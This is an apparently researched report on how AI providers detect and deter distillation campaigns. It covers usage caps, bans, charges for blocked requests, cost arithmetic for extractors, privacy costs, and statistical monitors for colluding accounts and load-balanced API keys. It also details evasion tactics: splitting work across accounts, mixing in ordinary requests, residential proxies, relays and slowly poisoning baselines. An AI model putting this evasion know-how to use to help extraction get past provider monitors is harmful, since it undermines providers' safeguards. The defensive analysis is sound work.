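A provider that is unsure about a new customer can still cap how much that customer collects in the first days. The joint advisory recommends watching for new accounts that immediately reach their maximum usage, and a cap lowers that maximum.

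Limiting how much new accounts can be used could have greatly increased the number of accounts needed for the campaign in Anthropic's June letter. Those accounts averaged about 1,150 exchanges each and, on the rough estimate given earlier, lasted about six days. If the provider had limited every account to 50 exchanges a day for its first week, each would have yielded at most 300, and the same 28.8 million exchanges would have taken 96,000 accounts instead of 25,000.

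Developers who start running a coding agent the day they sign up are the customers most likely to resent the cap. Such an agent can generate thousands of requests a day, according to Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026). The provider can lift the cap for customers who verify their identity or pay in advance. The cap does little against accounts that are already old when the extractor gets them, or against a relay whose accounts send six requests a day.

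The agencies also advise providers to compare each account's usage with its subscription and to look for enterprise-scale traffic. A $20 subscription that is busy at all hours, with several conversations running at once, probably serves more than one person. This check is good at finding shared subscriptions and resellers that put many customers on a few accounts.

Until recently, an alarm for very heavy use of a flat-price subscription would also have flagged many hobbyists. Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* (2026) describes how people ran independent agent programs on Claude's $20 subscriptions, sometimes around the clock, and so got expensive usage at a flat price. In April 2026 Anthropic made users of such programs pay through the API or a pay-as-you-go scheme. It had commercial reasons to do so, but the change should also help its defenders, because such heavy use now has fewer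 innocent explanations.

This check never flags customers who pay by the token, because their bills rise with their use. It therefore misses an extractor willing to pay the full API price. Some subscribers also work long hours, so a mismatch between payment and use is a better reason for a closer look or a temporary cap than for a ban.

### Bans and charges for blocked requests

An extractor whose account is banned loses access to it and any money paid in advance. Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts linked to distillation campaigns, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. KultureGeek reports that some bans came less than two hours after an operation began. If accounts in the spring lasted about six days, the fastest bans now come roughly 70 times sooner.

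These numbers are small compared with the company's ordinary enforcement. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 1.45 million accounts banned in the second half of 2025 for violations of every kind, or nearly 8,000 a day. An extractor's accounts can go unnoticed among those of spammers and fraudsters unless someone checks which accounts are linked.

Anthropic reports in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) that its new methods cut the data harvested by distillers by around 90% to 99%. That figure covers all the methods together, including new protections for the model's reasoning, so it does not show how much the bans achieved alone. Just Security is sceptical of bans and calls private defences triage, because operators replaced banned accounts within hours and the companies behind them suffered no real consequences. In its February memo, quoted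 by Just Security, OpenAI accused DeepSeek employees of getting around its access restrictions through third-party routers that disguised the source of their requests.

A mistaken ban hurts innocent customers much more than a cap does, particularly when their own product depends on the account. A quick appeal helps them, but extractors can also appeal to get their accounts back, and someone has to review the requests.

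Since 24 September, Anthropic has also charged for some requests that its filters block before the model answers, provided that the filter in question wrongly blocks fewer than 0.1% of requests, KultureGeek reports. The charge is meant to make repeated probing expensive. If blocked requests are charged, an extractor whose attempts succeed 5% of the time pays for an average of 20 requests per success instead of one. Each success would be 20 times as expensive if blocked and answered requests cost the same, but a blocked request probably costs less because the model writes no answer.

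Legitimate customers bear the same burden when the filters block their requests by mistake, as Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* points out. Even at an error rate of 0.1%, an agent that sends 2,000 requests a day could have two requests wrongly blocked every day. Someone whose work resembles extraction will see far more of these errors than someone planning a holiday.

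Tim Sweeney, the head of Epic Games, complained that Claude had blocked his work on set theory as "distillation", although he used a corporate account for only an hour or two a day. Championat's headline, *«Это просто мусор»: нейросеть Claude забанила главу Epic Games Тима Суини*, refers to a ban, but the complaint it quotes is about blocked work. One complaint is little evidence of the error rate, but it does show who is likely to be wrongly blocked, since mathematics involves the long, explicit reasoning that extractors want.

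Anthropic also bears a cost. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* reports that the company turned away significant revenue and trillions of tokens of traffic from malicious networks. Anthropic's statement gives no dollar figure. At an assumed average price of $5 per million tokens, one trillion tokens would bring in $5 million, and ten trillion would bring in $50 million, about 0.15% of the $33 billion the company earned in nine months. On that assumption, Anthropic refused far less revenue than it received from customers who broke its terms.

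### What an exchange costs the extractor

A fast ban can sharply raise the price an extractor pays per exchange, as some illustrative figures show. An extractor pays $20 for a month's subscription and sends 20 requests an hour, day and night. That makes 480 exchanges a day and 14,400 over 30 days, at about $0.0014 each. If the extractor expects a ban and instead sends 200 requests an hour, but the provider closes the account after two hours, the extractor gets only 400 exchanges and pays $0.05 for each, 36 times as much.

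The table adds two variations. In one, a cap of 20 requests an hour prevents new accounts from hurrying. In the other, the provider catches 90% of accounts after two hours and misses the rest for the whole month.

| What happens to the accounts | Exchanges per account | Cost per exchange | Accounts needed for a million exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|
| All last 30 days | 14,400 | $0.0014 | 70 |
| Banned after two hours, no cap | 400 | $0.05 | 2,500 |
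| Banned after two hours, with cap | 40 | $0.50 | 25,000 |
| Nine in ten banned after two hours, no cap | 1,800 on average | $0.011 | 556 |

Together, a cap and a fast ban make each exchange 360 times as expensive as in the first row. In the last row, ten accounts cost $200, and the single survivor supplies 14,400 of their 18,000 exchanges. A provider that bans 90% of accounts almost at once has raised the extractor's cost only eightfold. It would benefit from tracking how long its slowest bans take, because most of the exchanges come from the accounts it misses.

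Cost alone may not stop a large company. The largest campaign Anthropic has reported involved 151 million exchanges, which would cost about $210,000 at the first row's price and $7.6 million at the second's, and a major technology firm can afford either. But the second row would also require about 378,000 accounts, and finding that many may be harder than paying for them. Verification and bans therefore support each other, since losing an account matters more when it is hard to replace.

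The sum changes again when the extractor does not pay $20. Let *P* be the payment to the provider, *A* the cost of obtaining the account by other means (labour, forged papers or a thief's fee), *R* whatever other people pay to use it, and *E* the number of exchanges it yields. The cost per exchange is then

(*P* + *A* − *R*) / *E*.

With a free trial, *P* is zero. If setting up the account takes 50 cents' worth of labour, even an account that lasts two hours yields 400 exchanges at about a tenth of a cent each, slightly less than the undisturbed subscriber paid. A stolen account works the same way, except that the victim or the card company pays the bill. Fast bans still reduce *E*, but they can't raise the cost per exchange much while accounts are nearly free. The provider has to raise *A* by checking trials more strictly and protecting its customers' keys better.

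In a relay, *R* can exceed everything else. Suppose customers pay six cents a request for access to a model they can't buy directly. If an account has cost $20 by the time the provider bans it after 400 exchanges, it has earned $24. The operator makes a $4 profit and keeps 400 conversations as training data. Bans hurt the operator only when they push the price of an exchange above what customers will pay, or make the service so unreliable that customers leave. A reseller under that pressure may also be tempted to serve a cheaper model under the same name, which would make both the data and the service worse.

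### Privacy and the customers left out

Tighter account controls give providers more information about their users. When Anthropic announced in February that it had traced campaigns to particular laboratories, an X user remarked that the company was in effect advertising how easily it could identify its customers. PC Gamer's *Anthropic is loudly complaining about other companies using Claude* reported the remark without pursuing it. The remark deserves more attention because people tell chatbots about their health and legal troubles, and a provider that also holds their identity documents could expose both the conversations and the documents in a single breach.

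Providers respond that they aim the burden at a small group. Anthropic named particular types of account for stronger verification, and it says its filters' error rate is below 0.1%. The Frontier Model Forum says it does not want to discourage legitimate use, including authorised distillation. This is a fair reply about wrongly blocked requests, but it does not cover the handling of identity documents. Providers could do more there, for instance by deleting the documents once a check is complete and storing identity records apart from conversations.

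A low error rate also doesn't help people whom the rules exclude on purpose. If a doctoral student in Shanghai can't open an account, the system is working as intended, so the refusal doesn't count as a false positive. Anthropic defends its regional rules by arguing that companies controlled from excluded jurisdictions could use its models to advance their own AI, including through distillation. That argument has less force against a student, who may then turn to a reseller that logs the conversations and perhaps sells them.

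The exclusion also hurts the defender, because it sends honest users to the same resellers' accounts that extractors use. If the defender sold to individuals in China, some of those users would leave the resellers, and the remaining traffic on the resellers' accounts would be easier to judge. A laboratory's employees could also then sign up in their own names.

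## Finding colluding accounts from what they ask

An extractor's account that passes the sign-up checks and stays under the caps looks much like any other customer's, but the provider can still compare what different accounts ask. The data-analyst prompt that Anthropic described seemed harmless until variations of it arrived from hundreds of accounts. Anthropic says it has built tools to find coordinated activity across many accounts, but gives no details of how they work or how often they make mistakes. The best public evidence on such tools comes from academic tests.

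### Judging one account at a time

Early detectors examined each customer separately. *PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2018) describes one for image classifiers. Extractors at the time had few real images, so they generated artificial ones, spaced to reveal as much as possible about the model. PRADA measures how far each new image from a customer lies from the nearest earlier image that the model put in the same class. An honest customer's distances roughly follow a bell curve, while artificial images produce spikes. Once a customer has sent about 100 images, PRADA runs a standard statistical test and raises an alarm if the distances fit a bell curve badly.

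On models that recognise handwritten digits and traffic signs, PRADA caught both previously published attacks without a false alarm. It needed between 120 and 430 images to detect one and more than 5,000 to detect the other. But a car that photographs the same sign repeatedly as it drives closer also produces unusual distances. When PRADA was set to tolerate such cars, it missed one of the new attacks that Juuti and colleagues had devised. Juuti and colleagues also acknowledged that an extractor with enough accounts could evade the detector altogether.

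Dividing a campaign among many accounts makes it harder for monitors of this kind to detect. Suppose 10% of ordinary requests concern mathematics, but 20% of a campaign's do. If one account sends 1,600 campaign requests, about 320 concern mathematics, where the provider would expect 160. Chance variation has a standard deviation of √(1,600 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 12, so the excess is more than 13 standard deviations and easy to detect. If 50 accounts send 32 requests each, the average account asks about mathematics 6.4 times, where the provider would expect 3.2. That excess is less than two standard deviations, and among 10,000 honest accounts, hundreds would deviate as much by chance. Combining the 50 accounts' requests would restore the excess of 13 standard deviations, but the provider does not know which accounts to combine.

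### Comparing a window of traffic with the past

One approach is to test traffic without separating it by account. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (Liu, Guo and Dong, 2026) tests whether a window of traffic, usually 1,500 requests from one or many accounts, differs as a whole from past benign traffic.

An encoder, which is a small model trained to represent meaning, turns each request into a vector (a list of numbers). Two questions about braking cars get vectors that lie close together, and a request for a birthday poem gets one further away. The test then compares the window with a batch of past requests, using a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. If *x*₁, …, *x*ₘ are the vectors of the past requests and *y*₁, …, *y*ₙ those of the window, then

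MMD² = 1/(*m*(*m* − 1)) · Σ *k*(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ) + 1/(*n*(*n* − 1)) · Σ *k*(*y*ᵢ, *y*ⱼ) − 2/(*mn*) · Σ *k*(*x*ᵢ, *y*ⱼ),

where the first two sums leave out the comparison of a request with itself. The function *k* measures how similar two vectors are. It equals 1 when they are identical and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The first term is therefore the average similarity among past requests, the second is the average similarity within the window, and the third is twice the average similarity between the two.

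If the window is ordinary, all three averages are about the same, say 0.30, and the result is 0.30 + 0.30 − 2 × 0.30 = 0. A campaign aimed at one narrow skill sends requests that resemble each other more (say 0.50) and past traffic less (say 0.25), so the result is 0.30 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.25 = 0.30.

The provider needs a threshold because chance alone moves the result a little above or below zero. Liu and colleagues set one without any examples of attacks. They drew two batches of past benign requests, calculated the MMD between them, and repeated this 1,000 times. The threshold is the value that 95% of the results fell below.

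The measured false-positive rate (the share of honest windows wrongly flagged) was only 0.3%, well below the 5% that rule might suggest. The main reason is that the test averages each new window's score over 20 batches of past traffic, which removes much of the chance variation that remains in the single comparisons used to set the threshold. With just one batch, the rate was 5.3%.

The test caught 59.0% of windows in which attack requests made up 5% of the total, 93.7% at a share of 10%, and all of them at 25%. Detection falls steeply at low shares because, when a share *ρ* of the window comes from a campaign, the true gap is *ρ*² times what it would be if the whole window did. The gap of 0.30 in the example shrinks to 0.003 at a share of 10%, and to 0.00075 at 5%. Larger windows help because they contain less noise. On a subset of the data, detection at a 5% share rose from 1.2% with windows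 of 100 requests to 74.4% with windows of 1,500.

These rates are averages over 14 pairings of attack requests with normal ones, and they vary widely between pairings. At a 5% share, the test caught every window in which the attack requests followed a template, but only 4% of windows in two pairings where the attack text came from Wikipedia and resembled the normal requests in subject. PRADA did far worse. When Liu and colleagues applied it to text as its designers intended, it did about as well as chance, flagging 51.6% of honest users and 49.0% of attackers.

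The window test also requires a history free of attack requests. When attack requests made up 5% of the history, the test flagged 62.7% of honest windows. It caught only 0.3% of windows with a 5% share of attack requests, because those windows now matched the history. A provider that discovers an old campaign should therefore remove that campaign's requests from the history before setting new thresholds.

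Most of the normal requests in these experiments came from a single task, such as classifying film reviews. A provider's real users ask about many subjects, and their interests change from week to week. When Khilar applied the test to real chat traffic, the false alarm rate was 11.6%, although the threshold was meant to give 1%.

### Ordinary users who act alike

Khilar's own monitor looks for groups of accounts with similar requests. The data came from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and Khilar counted each scrambled internet address as one account. Khilar designed the monitor using about a million messages from April 2023 to April 2024, then froze the design and tested it once on 17 later weeks. Each simulated campaign sent about 1,640 requests a week from its 50 accounts, at ordinary volumes. Khilar also recorded 184 predictions before running the experiments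 and published them all, including the 74 that failed, which makes the positive results easier to trust.

A search for similar accounts always finds some, because ordinary users often act alike without planning to copy a model. Hundreds of students ask about the same problems before a homework deadline, and a company's scripts may send nearly identical requests from several accounts. Such benign coordination creates what Khilar calls the benign-coordination barrier.

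Each week, the monitor scores every group for how unusual it is and keeps the highest score. The barrier is the level that this score exceeds in only a small share *α* of the weeks without a campaign. The monitor can detect a campaign only if its score is above the barrier, so a provider with few students could easily detect a campaign that a provider serving whole schools would miss. The barrier can also change over time. One of Khilar's measures of how strongly accounts resemble each other was 1.14 times its chance level in the first period and 2.22 times in the second.

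If honest users behave exactly like the campaign, they limit how often any test can catch it. When such a group appears in a share *π* of weeks, a test with a false-positive rate of *α* can catch the campaign at most *α*/*π* of the time, because it flags the honest group equally often and those flags are false positives. With *α* at 1% and a matching group in one week out of five, the provider catches the campaign at most 5% of the time.

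Khilar's warning about relays is based on this limit, since *π* is 1 if honest accounts with the same behaviour are present every week. But Khilar did not simulate a relay, and a real one may not match ordinary accounts exactly. An account that carries several strangers' conversations might jump between subjects more than one person would. An operator that forwards only the most valuable requests also changes the mix of topics. Moonshot allegedly forwarded only some of its customers' requests, which might change the mix detectably, although six requests a day per account give a monitor little data.

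### Why direction matters more than size

One proxy network mixed in ordinary requests, which makes each account look less unusual. This tactic defeated Khilar's first monitor. The repaired version uses the direction in which an account departs from normal traffic, not how far it departs.

For each account, the monitor calculates what users from the previous four weeks would have asked in the same number of requests, and subtracts that from what the account asked. The result is a vector whose length shows how unusual the account is and whose direction shows which topics make it unusual.

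With only two topics, mathematics and chemistry, a student who asks only about chemistry homework might have the arrow (0, 9), while two accounts in a mathematics campaign might have (6, 1) and (6, −1). If each campaign account replaces half of its requests with ordinary ones, their arrows shrink to (3, 0.5) and (3, −0.5). A monitor that gives most weight to long arrows would then focus on the innocent student.

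The direction-based monitor compares accounts by the cosine of the angle between their arrows,

cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (‖*a*‖ ‖*b*‖),

which is 1 when two arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For the two campaign accounts it is 0.95 both before and after the ordinary requests are mixed in, because halving an arrow doesn't turn it. In practice the ordinary requests also add some noise. But 50 accounts that all lean towards mathematics still stand out as a group, while the chemistry student has no companions.

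The monitor calculates this cosine for every pair of accounts, finds the group with the highest agreement, and compares that group's score with the scores from past weeks. The table gives results for the 17 later weeks.

| Traffic added to the week | Caught, weighing size | Caught, comparing direction |
|---|---|---|
| Simple campaign, mathematics questions | 86% | 100% |
| Same campaign, half ordinary requests | 0% | 57% |
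| Campaign that closely resembles users' requests | 0% | 4% |
| Honest customer's mathematics benchmark, ten accounts | 87% | 100% |
| Honest customer's mathematics benchmark, three accounts | 88% | 34% |
| False alarms in weeks without a campaign | 1.8% | 1.9% |

The three main versions of the monitor caught simple campaigns in 86% to 100% of weeks. Their false-positive rates were about twice the intended 1%, and Khilar advises providers to expect the same. The direction-based monitor caught the half-ordinary campaign in 50% to 57% of weeks across repeated runs, and in 96% when Khilar included all accounts with at least five requests that week.

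An alarm identifies only some of the colluding accounts. In the tests on the earlier data, at least 94% of the accounts flagged by the size-based monitor were colluders, but they made up only 12% to 31% of the campaign. A provider that banned them and stopped investigating would leave most of the campaign running.

Like the window test, the monitor can learn to treat a campaign as normal. When a campaign grew gradually during the weeks used to set the threshold, the direction-based monitor's detection rate fell from 98% to 32%. Khilar recommends keeping frozen copies of older traffic for comparison. In one test of the size-based monitor, this raised detection of such a campaign from 12% to 44%, but with 5.2% false alarms.

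### Large populations and honest benchmarks

In Khilar's main tests, colluders made up 14% to 50% of the accounts, far more than any large provider should expect. At shares of 2.5% or below, Khilar found no monitor that both caught campaigns reliably and kept false alarms near the intended rate. For a provider with five million customers, even Alibaba's 3,500 accounts would be only 0.07% of the total.

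Khilar built populations of up to 10,000 accounts and, as a check, gave the scoring formula the true list of colluders. The colluders scored above the threshold every time, so the evidence was still in the traffic. The monitor failed because it had picked out some other group, usually honest users who resembled each other more than the colluders did.

Dividing customers into small groups and checking each one fails if the groups separate the colluders. Khilar tried small groups with one colluder each, and every detector failed in all 352 tests. Grouping accounts by sign-up week or payment method could work better, since a campaign's accounts may share these, but Khilar did not test this.

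The monitor also cannot distinguish extraction from other activity on the same topic. Khilar designed its score to detect machine-generated training questions, but it caught campaigns of questions written by people more often (94% against 79%). It detects groups of accounts that have moved towards a topic ordinary users seldom raise. A customer who tests a model on a mathematics benchmark from ten accounts fits this pattern, and the table shows that both versions flagged this customer about as often as the campaign.

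Honest customers could be mistaken for colluders, including scientists who buy access from unofficial resellers. A reviewer can check whether the flagged requests match a published benchmark. This check would clear many honest customers but not settle every case, because a distiller can also train on the answers to benchmark questions.

The size-based monitor rarely flags traffic that covers many subjects. Honest customers who ran a test of general knowledge set it off in only 2% to 7% of weeks, but it also caught a campaign that drew on a broad collection of instructions only 1% of the time. It is therefore best suited to detecting campaigns that target a narrow skill. MiniMax's alleged focus on coding and tool use would be narrow in one sense, but coding is among the most common things customers ask for, so such a campaign would stand out less than one on an unusual subject.

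### How long detection takes

A provider that cannot recognise a campaign in one week can add up the evidence over several. Khilar uses a standard result from statistics, which gives the average time that the best possible test needs:

weeks ≈ ln(1/*α*) / *D*.

Here *α* is the permitted chance of a false alarm, and *D* measures how different the weekly scores are with and without the campaign. If *D* is 0.5, a typical week's score is about 1.65 times as likely with a campaign as without one, since *e*^0.5 ≈ 1.65. The test multiplies these weekly factors together and raises the alarm when the product reaches 1/*α*. For *α* = 0.01 the threshold is 100, and reaching it takes ln 100 / 0.5 ≈ 9 weeks. If the campaign resembles ordinary traffic so closely that *D* is only 0.05, each week contributes a factor of about 1.05, and detection takes about 92 weeks.

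As long as some difference remains, then, blending in only delays detection. But an alarm after nearly two years is of little use to the provider, because by then the student is finished and the teacher is probably obsolete. Alibaba's alleged campaign from May to July lasted about 13 weeks. To detect a campaign of that length before it ends, the provider needs a *D* of at least 4.6 / 13 ≈ 0.35. Even then, the alarm may not come until the last week, when the extractor already has nearly everything it wanted.

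Real monitors are slower still, because the formula assumes that the provider knows exactly how the scores behave with and without a campaign. Khilar tested a practical method that keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm below 1%. It took about three weeks to flag even an obvious campaign. A provider can respond sooner by acting on the first week above the threshold, but false alarms then accumulate. This rule raised at least one false alarm in about a quarter of simulated 16-week periods with no campaign.

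### What an undetected campaign gains

Khilar also trained a small student model, SmolLM2 with 360 million weights, on the exchanges that each campaign would have collected. Before this training, the student solved 3.5% of a set of school mathematics problems. After training on 3,000 exchanges from the simple campaign, which the monitors caught easily, it solved 10.4 percentage points more. When half the requests were ordinary, the gain fell to 7.6 points.

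Campaigns that evaded every detector did worse. One gained 2.2 points and the best gained 4.4, which is 42% of what the simple campaign achieved with the same number of exchanges. They were limited because few questions were both useful for training and indistinguishable from those of real users. Liu and colleagues found a similar trade-off in one of their pairings. Choosing requests to resemble normal traffic cut detection at a 5% share from 84% to 70%, but also lowered the student's accuracy from 76% to 67%.

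If this holds generally, a monitor can be useful even when extractors know how to evade it, because evasion leaves them with worse data. The evidence is still limited. Khilar's comparison used one small student model, one set of problems and two training runs, and took the answers from existing datasets and chat records instead of querying a live teacher model. The test had only 400 problems, so the covert campaigns' gains amount to 4 to 18 more correct answers.

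Another student in the same study, however, Qwen2.5 with 500 million weights, gained 9.8 points from the first 100 mathematics exchanges and nothing further from 900. It apparently already had the skill and needed to learn only the expected form of the answers, so mixing ordinary requests into the campaign did not measurably reduce its gain. The companies accused of extraction train far more capable students, which already have many of the skills in question. For those skills, evading a monitor may hinder extraction very little. A relay operator also has no shortage of natural requests, since its customers supply them.

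The chat data is also limited because WildChat records consumer conversations, while much of the reported extraction involved coding agents and other software. A whole household may share one IP address, and one person may use several. Khilar also excluded accounts with few requests, which a patient extractor might use.

### How many flags are correct

Even a detector with a low error rate can flag more honest customers than colluders, because there are far more honest customers. If 500 of a provider's 100,000 accounts collude, a detector that catches 95% of colluders correctly flags 475 accounts. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it also flags about 100 of the 99,500 honest accounts, so 83% of its flags are correct. At a rate of 1%, it flags 995 honest accounts, and only 32% of its flags are correct.

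| Colluding accounts in 100,000 | False-positive rate | Colluders flagged | Honest accounts flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.1% | 475 | About 100 | 83% |
| 500 | 1% | 475 | 995 | 32% |
| 50 | 0.1% | About 48 | About 100 | 32% |

The detector has the same error rates in the last row as in the first, but the campaign has a tenth as many accounts, so two-thirds of the flags are wrong. To judge a detector, a provider needs to know its error rates and have some idea of how many colluders there are.

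A provider has to know whether an error rate is per request, per account or per group of requests. Anthropic's rate of less than 0.1%, reported by The Straits Times, is for filters that judge requests, not accounts. If errors were independent and occurred at a rate of 0.1%, an honest account would have a 63% chance of at least one false flag after 1,000 requests. Banning accounts at the first flag would then remove most heavy users. Liu and colleagues measured a rate of 0.3% for windows of 1,500 requests. A service that handles ten million requests a day would have about 6,700 such windows and about 20 false alarms daily, each involving up to 1,500 accounts.

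These numbers are a reason to use an alarm only to start an investigation, and to penalise an account only after a second kind of evidence confirms the flag. In the 1% example, suppose a second check confirms 80% of the flagged colluders and wrongly confirms 5% of the flagged honest accounts. Of the 1,470 flagged accounts, 380 colluders and about 50 honest customers would remain, raising the share of correct flags from 32% to 88%. The second check could look for shared payment cards or use the timing of requests, which is the subject of *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction* (2026).

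The provider can also test a flagged group by slowing it down in randomly chosen weeks and watching whether its work moves to other accounts. In Khilar's simulations, this exposed every campaign that moved its work. But the test took twelve weeks, and an honest team whose accounts shared a job queue triggered it 82% to 98% of the time.

Comparing requests works better when the provider already knows some of the colluders. Starting from 30% of a campaign's accounts, Khilar searched for others that deviated in the same direction and ended up with 96% to 100% of the campaign, even among 10,000 accounts. That search used the true size of the campaign, which a provider would have to guess. An honest company's staff might also share a payment card, working hours and a subject, so a provider that treats these as three independent signs of guilt will be too confident that the accounts are colluding.

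## Finding colluding accounts from timing and shared infrastructure

Colluding accounts can ask different questions and still share a payment card, a network address or the software that controls them. A provider can look for these traces without reading requests, which helps when it does not store those requests. While investigating biological research, Anthropic found a platform that accessed Claude from a region the company does not serve and used a service without data retention to hide its users' requests.

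### Joining accounts into groups

An investigator can draw each account as a point and connect two points when the accounts share something, such as a card, an address, a device, a sign-up pattern or a long identical prompt. If accounts A and B use the same card, and B and C use the same device, all three fall into one group, even though A and C have nothing in common.

Chance matches can make such a graph useless, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of accounts. A provider with 100,000 accounts has about 5 billion pairs. If unrelated accounts match by chance once in a million pairs, the graph contains 5,000 false connections, most of which link only two accounts. If they match once in 10,000 pairs, the average account has ten false connections, and nearly all the customers merge into one group. Strangers rarely share a card number, but thousands may share a university's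 network address. An investigator therefore has to give more weight to rare attributes, or require several common ones before connecting two accounts.

A single strong link between accounts can be enough to start an investigation. In another case, Anthropic found that the operators of an account opened with a random email address logged in through the same proxies as a set of accounts it had already banned. The account belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers, who had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days.

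Sign-up dates can also connect accounts. According to Adevărul's *Mii de conturi false, folosite pentru accesarea modelelor Anthropic*, which relays a CNBC report, one warning sign is a very large number of new accounts appearing at the same time. This is a weak sign by itself, since a product launch or the start of a university term has the same effect.

Operators try to avoid leaving links between their accounts. Anthropic reports that the first pool of accounts Alibaba allegedly used relied on residential proxies, disposable email addresses and virtual payment cards. A residential proxy sends traffic through a home internet connection, so each account seems to belong to a different household. Investigators then have only weaker links, such as the same card issuer or email service, which many honest customers also use.

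Real people open some of the accounts. Cheng's *The Indonesians Paid $1 to Open Claude Accounts for Chinese Strangers* describes resellers who recruit Indonesians to open and verify accounts for buyers in China. One recruit earned about a dollar for opening an account with an email address and payment card that the brokers supplied. An identity check on such an account finds a real person, but the card may still link the account to others from the same broker. Those links lead to the broker, and many of the broker's buyers are probably developers who just want to use Claude. A group in the graph is therefore often one supplier's stock of accounts, which may serve several campaigns and many harmless customers.

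### Fake identities and synchronised accounts

Computer scientists were studying this problem long before there were language models to copy. In 2002 John Douceur of Microsoft Research named it the Sybil attack and argued that a network can hardly stop one participant from posing as many without a central authority to vouch for identities. *Uncovering Social Network Sybils in the Wild* (Yang, Wilson and colleagues, 2014) defines Sybil accounts as fake identities that unfairly increase the power or resources of a single malicious user. An AI provider can act as a central authority and check identities, but the Indonesian recruits show that such checks have limits.

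Social networks began to assess groups of accounts as well as individual ones. *Detecting Clusters of Fake Accounts in Online Social Networks* describes a system that classifies a whole cluster at once, because a single fake account may have a realistic name and a believable profile.

The best-documented system of this kind, described in *Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2014), looks for accounts that act together. In one example, 450 Facebook accounts uploaded spam photos to promote diet pills. Over a week, these accounts switched among a small set of network addresses, while 450 ordinary users uploaded photos at scattered times from many addresses.

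SynchroTrap, a system for detecting malicious accounts, matches two actions if they happen within a set time of each other, such as an hour, and share a network address or a target, such as the account being followed. The similarity of two accounts is the number of matches divided by the number of distinct actions, with each matched pair counted once. If two accounts upload ten photos each and eight of the uploads match, their similarity is 8 / (10 + 10 − 8), or about 0.67. SynchroTrap groups similar accounts into clusters and flags clusters above a certain size. In one month at Facebook and Instagram, it found more than two million malicious accounts. Security specialists inspected a sample and judged over 99% of the flags correct.

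Cao and colleagues think that attackers' accounts act in unison because attackers have few machines and their customers set deadlines. Extractors also have limited machines and may be in a hurry. But a social network can see an attack's target, such as a page that thousands of accounts suddenly like, while an AI provider has no equivalent unless the campaign reuses a prompt. Accounts in an extraction campaign may also take turns instead of acting in unison, because software spreads the work evenly among them.

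### The rhythm of shared software

In February, Anthropic said the coordinated timing of DeepSeek's accounts suggested "load balancing", which means spreading work over several channels so that none is overloaded. *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction*, a second study by Khilar, examines the traces load balancing leaves in a provider's logs. The method needs only the time each request arrived and the time its answer finished.

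Suppose a campaign has 40 API keys, one for each account, and eight workers. Each worker is a running copy of the client program that sends a request, waits for the whole answer and then sends another. A dispatcher program chooses the key for each request. The provider can't see the workers, but it can see that the 40 keys together never have more than eight requests in progress, and that whenever one key falls idle, another soon becomes busy.

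Khilar measures this with the occupancy ratio,

*R* = Var(*N*) / [Var(*X*₁) + Var(*X*₂) + … + Var(*X*ₘ)],

where *X*ᵢ is the number of requests in progress on key *i* at a given moment, *N* is the total for all *m* keys, and Var is the variance over time.

If the eight workers never pause, and no key handles two requests at once, each of the 40 keys is busy a fifth of the time. Each key's variance is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, and the 40 variances add up to 6.4. The campaign's total is always eight, so its variance is 0 and *R* is 0. For 40 independent customers who were each busy a fifth of the time, the total would have a variance of 6.4, and *R* would be 1. Real workers pause between requests, which lets the campaign's total vary a little. If each worker is busy 80% of the time and picks keys at random, *R* is about 0.2.

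An *R* below 1 therefore means that the keys take turns, while independent customers produce an *R* near 1. An *R* above 1 means that the keys tend to be busy at the same time, which can happen when one program sends work to all of them at once or when the provider's servers slow down and everyone's answers take longer. A slow server can only raise *R*, so it does not make honest customers look as if they were taking turns. In Khilar's live test, random groups of 40 simulated users had an average *R* of about 1.00, with a standard deviation of 0.05. Eight workers that chose among 40 keys at random had an *R* of about 0.08.

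A relay can have an *R* near 1 because it forwards requests whenever its users send them, without waiting for earlier answers. It may still leave a trace if it uses its accounts in a fixed order. Accounts next to each other on the operator's list are then busy at overlapping times, and every account receives almost the same number of requests. The provider can use these patterns to find some relays whose requests look entirely ordinary, but not relays that pick accounts at random.

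### From a few known accounts to the rest

The main use of timing is to find more colluding accounts from a few that another method has already identified, called the seed. Khilar's method compares every other account with the seed in three ways. It checks whether the account tends to be busy when the seed is idle, whether requests on one often start within a second of an answer ending on the other, and whether both are busy at the same time. The method then hides each seed account in turn, tests which comparison finds it most easily, and ranks all the other accounts by that comparison.

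Khilar reports the quality of the ranking as AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen account from the campaign ranks above a randomly chosen unrelated one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

Khilar ran the live test on two copies of a small language model serving 742 keys, with simulated customers and campaigns. Another test used three separate hours of logs from Chutes, a public AI platform, with 1,611 to 3,069 active accounts in each. The logs contained no known campaigns, so Khilar added simulated ones. In both tests, a seed of 20% of a pool was enough to rank the rest with an AUC of 0.92 to 1.00 within 20 minutes. This held for four kinds of pool: one that chose keys at random, one that assigned each task to a key by a fixed formula, one that sent every request on two keys and kept the faster answer, and a legitimate company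 that spread its work over ten of its own keys.

| Test | Live deployment | Production trace |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking the rest of four kinds of pool from a 20% seed | AUC 0.92–1.00 | AUC 0.94–1.00 |
| Identifying the kind of dispatcher behind a given group | 12 of 12 correct | 10 of 11 correct |
| Finding an added pool that rotates its keys, without a seed | All 40 keys found | Not found |
| Random groups of real accounts wrongly flagged | – | 0–4% |

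Expansion worked less well for other pools. The AUC was between 0.6 and 0.85 when the dispatcher stayed with a key for some time, favoured idle keys or rotated through them in order. It was 0.5, no better than chance, for AI agents that kept one key throughout a task.

A high AUC can also mislead a provider with many customers. The average number of unrelated accounts that rank above a campaign account is

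(1 − AUC) × the number of unrelated accounts.

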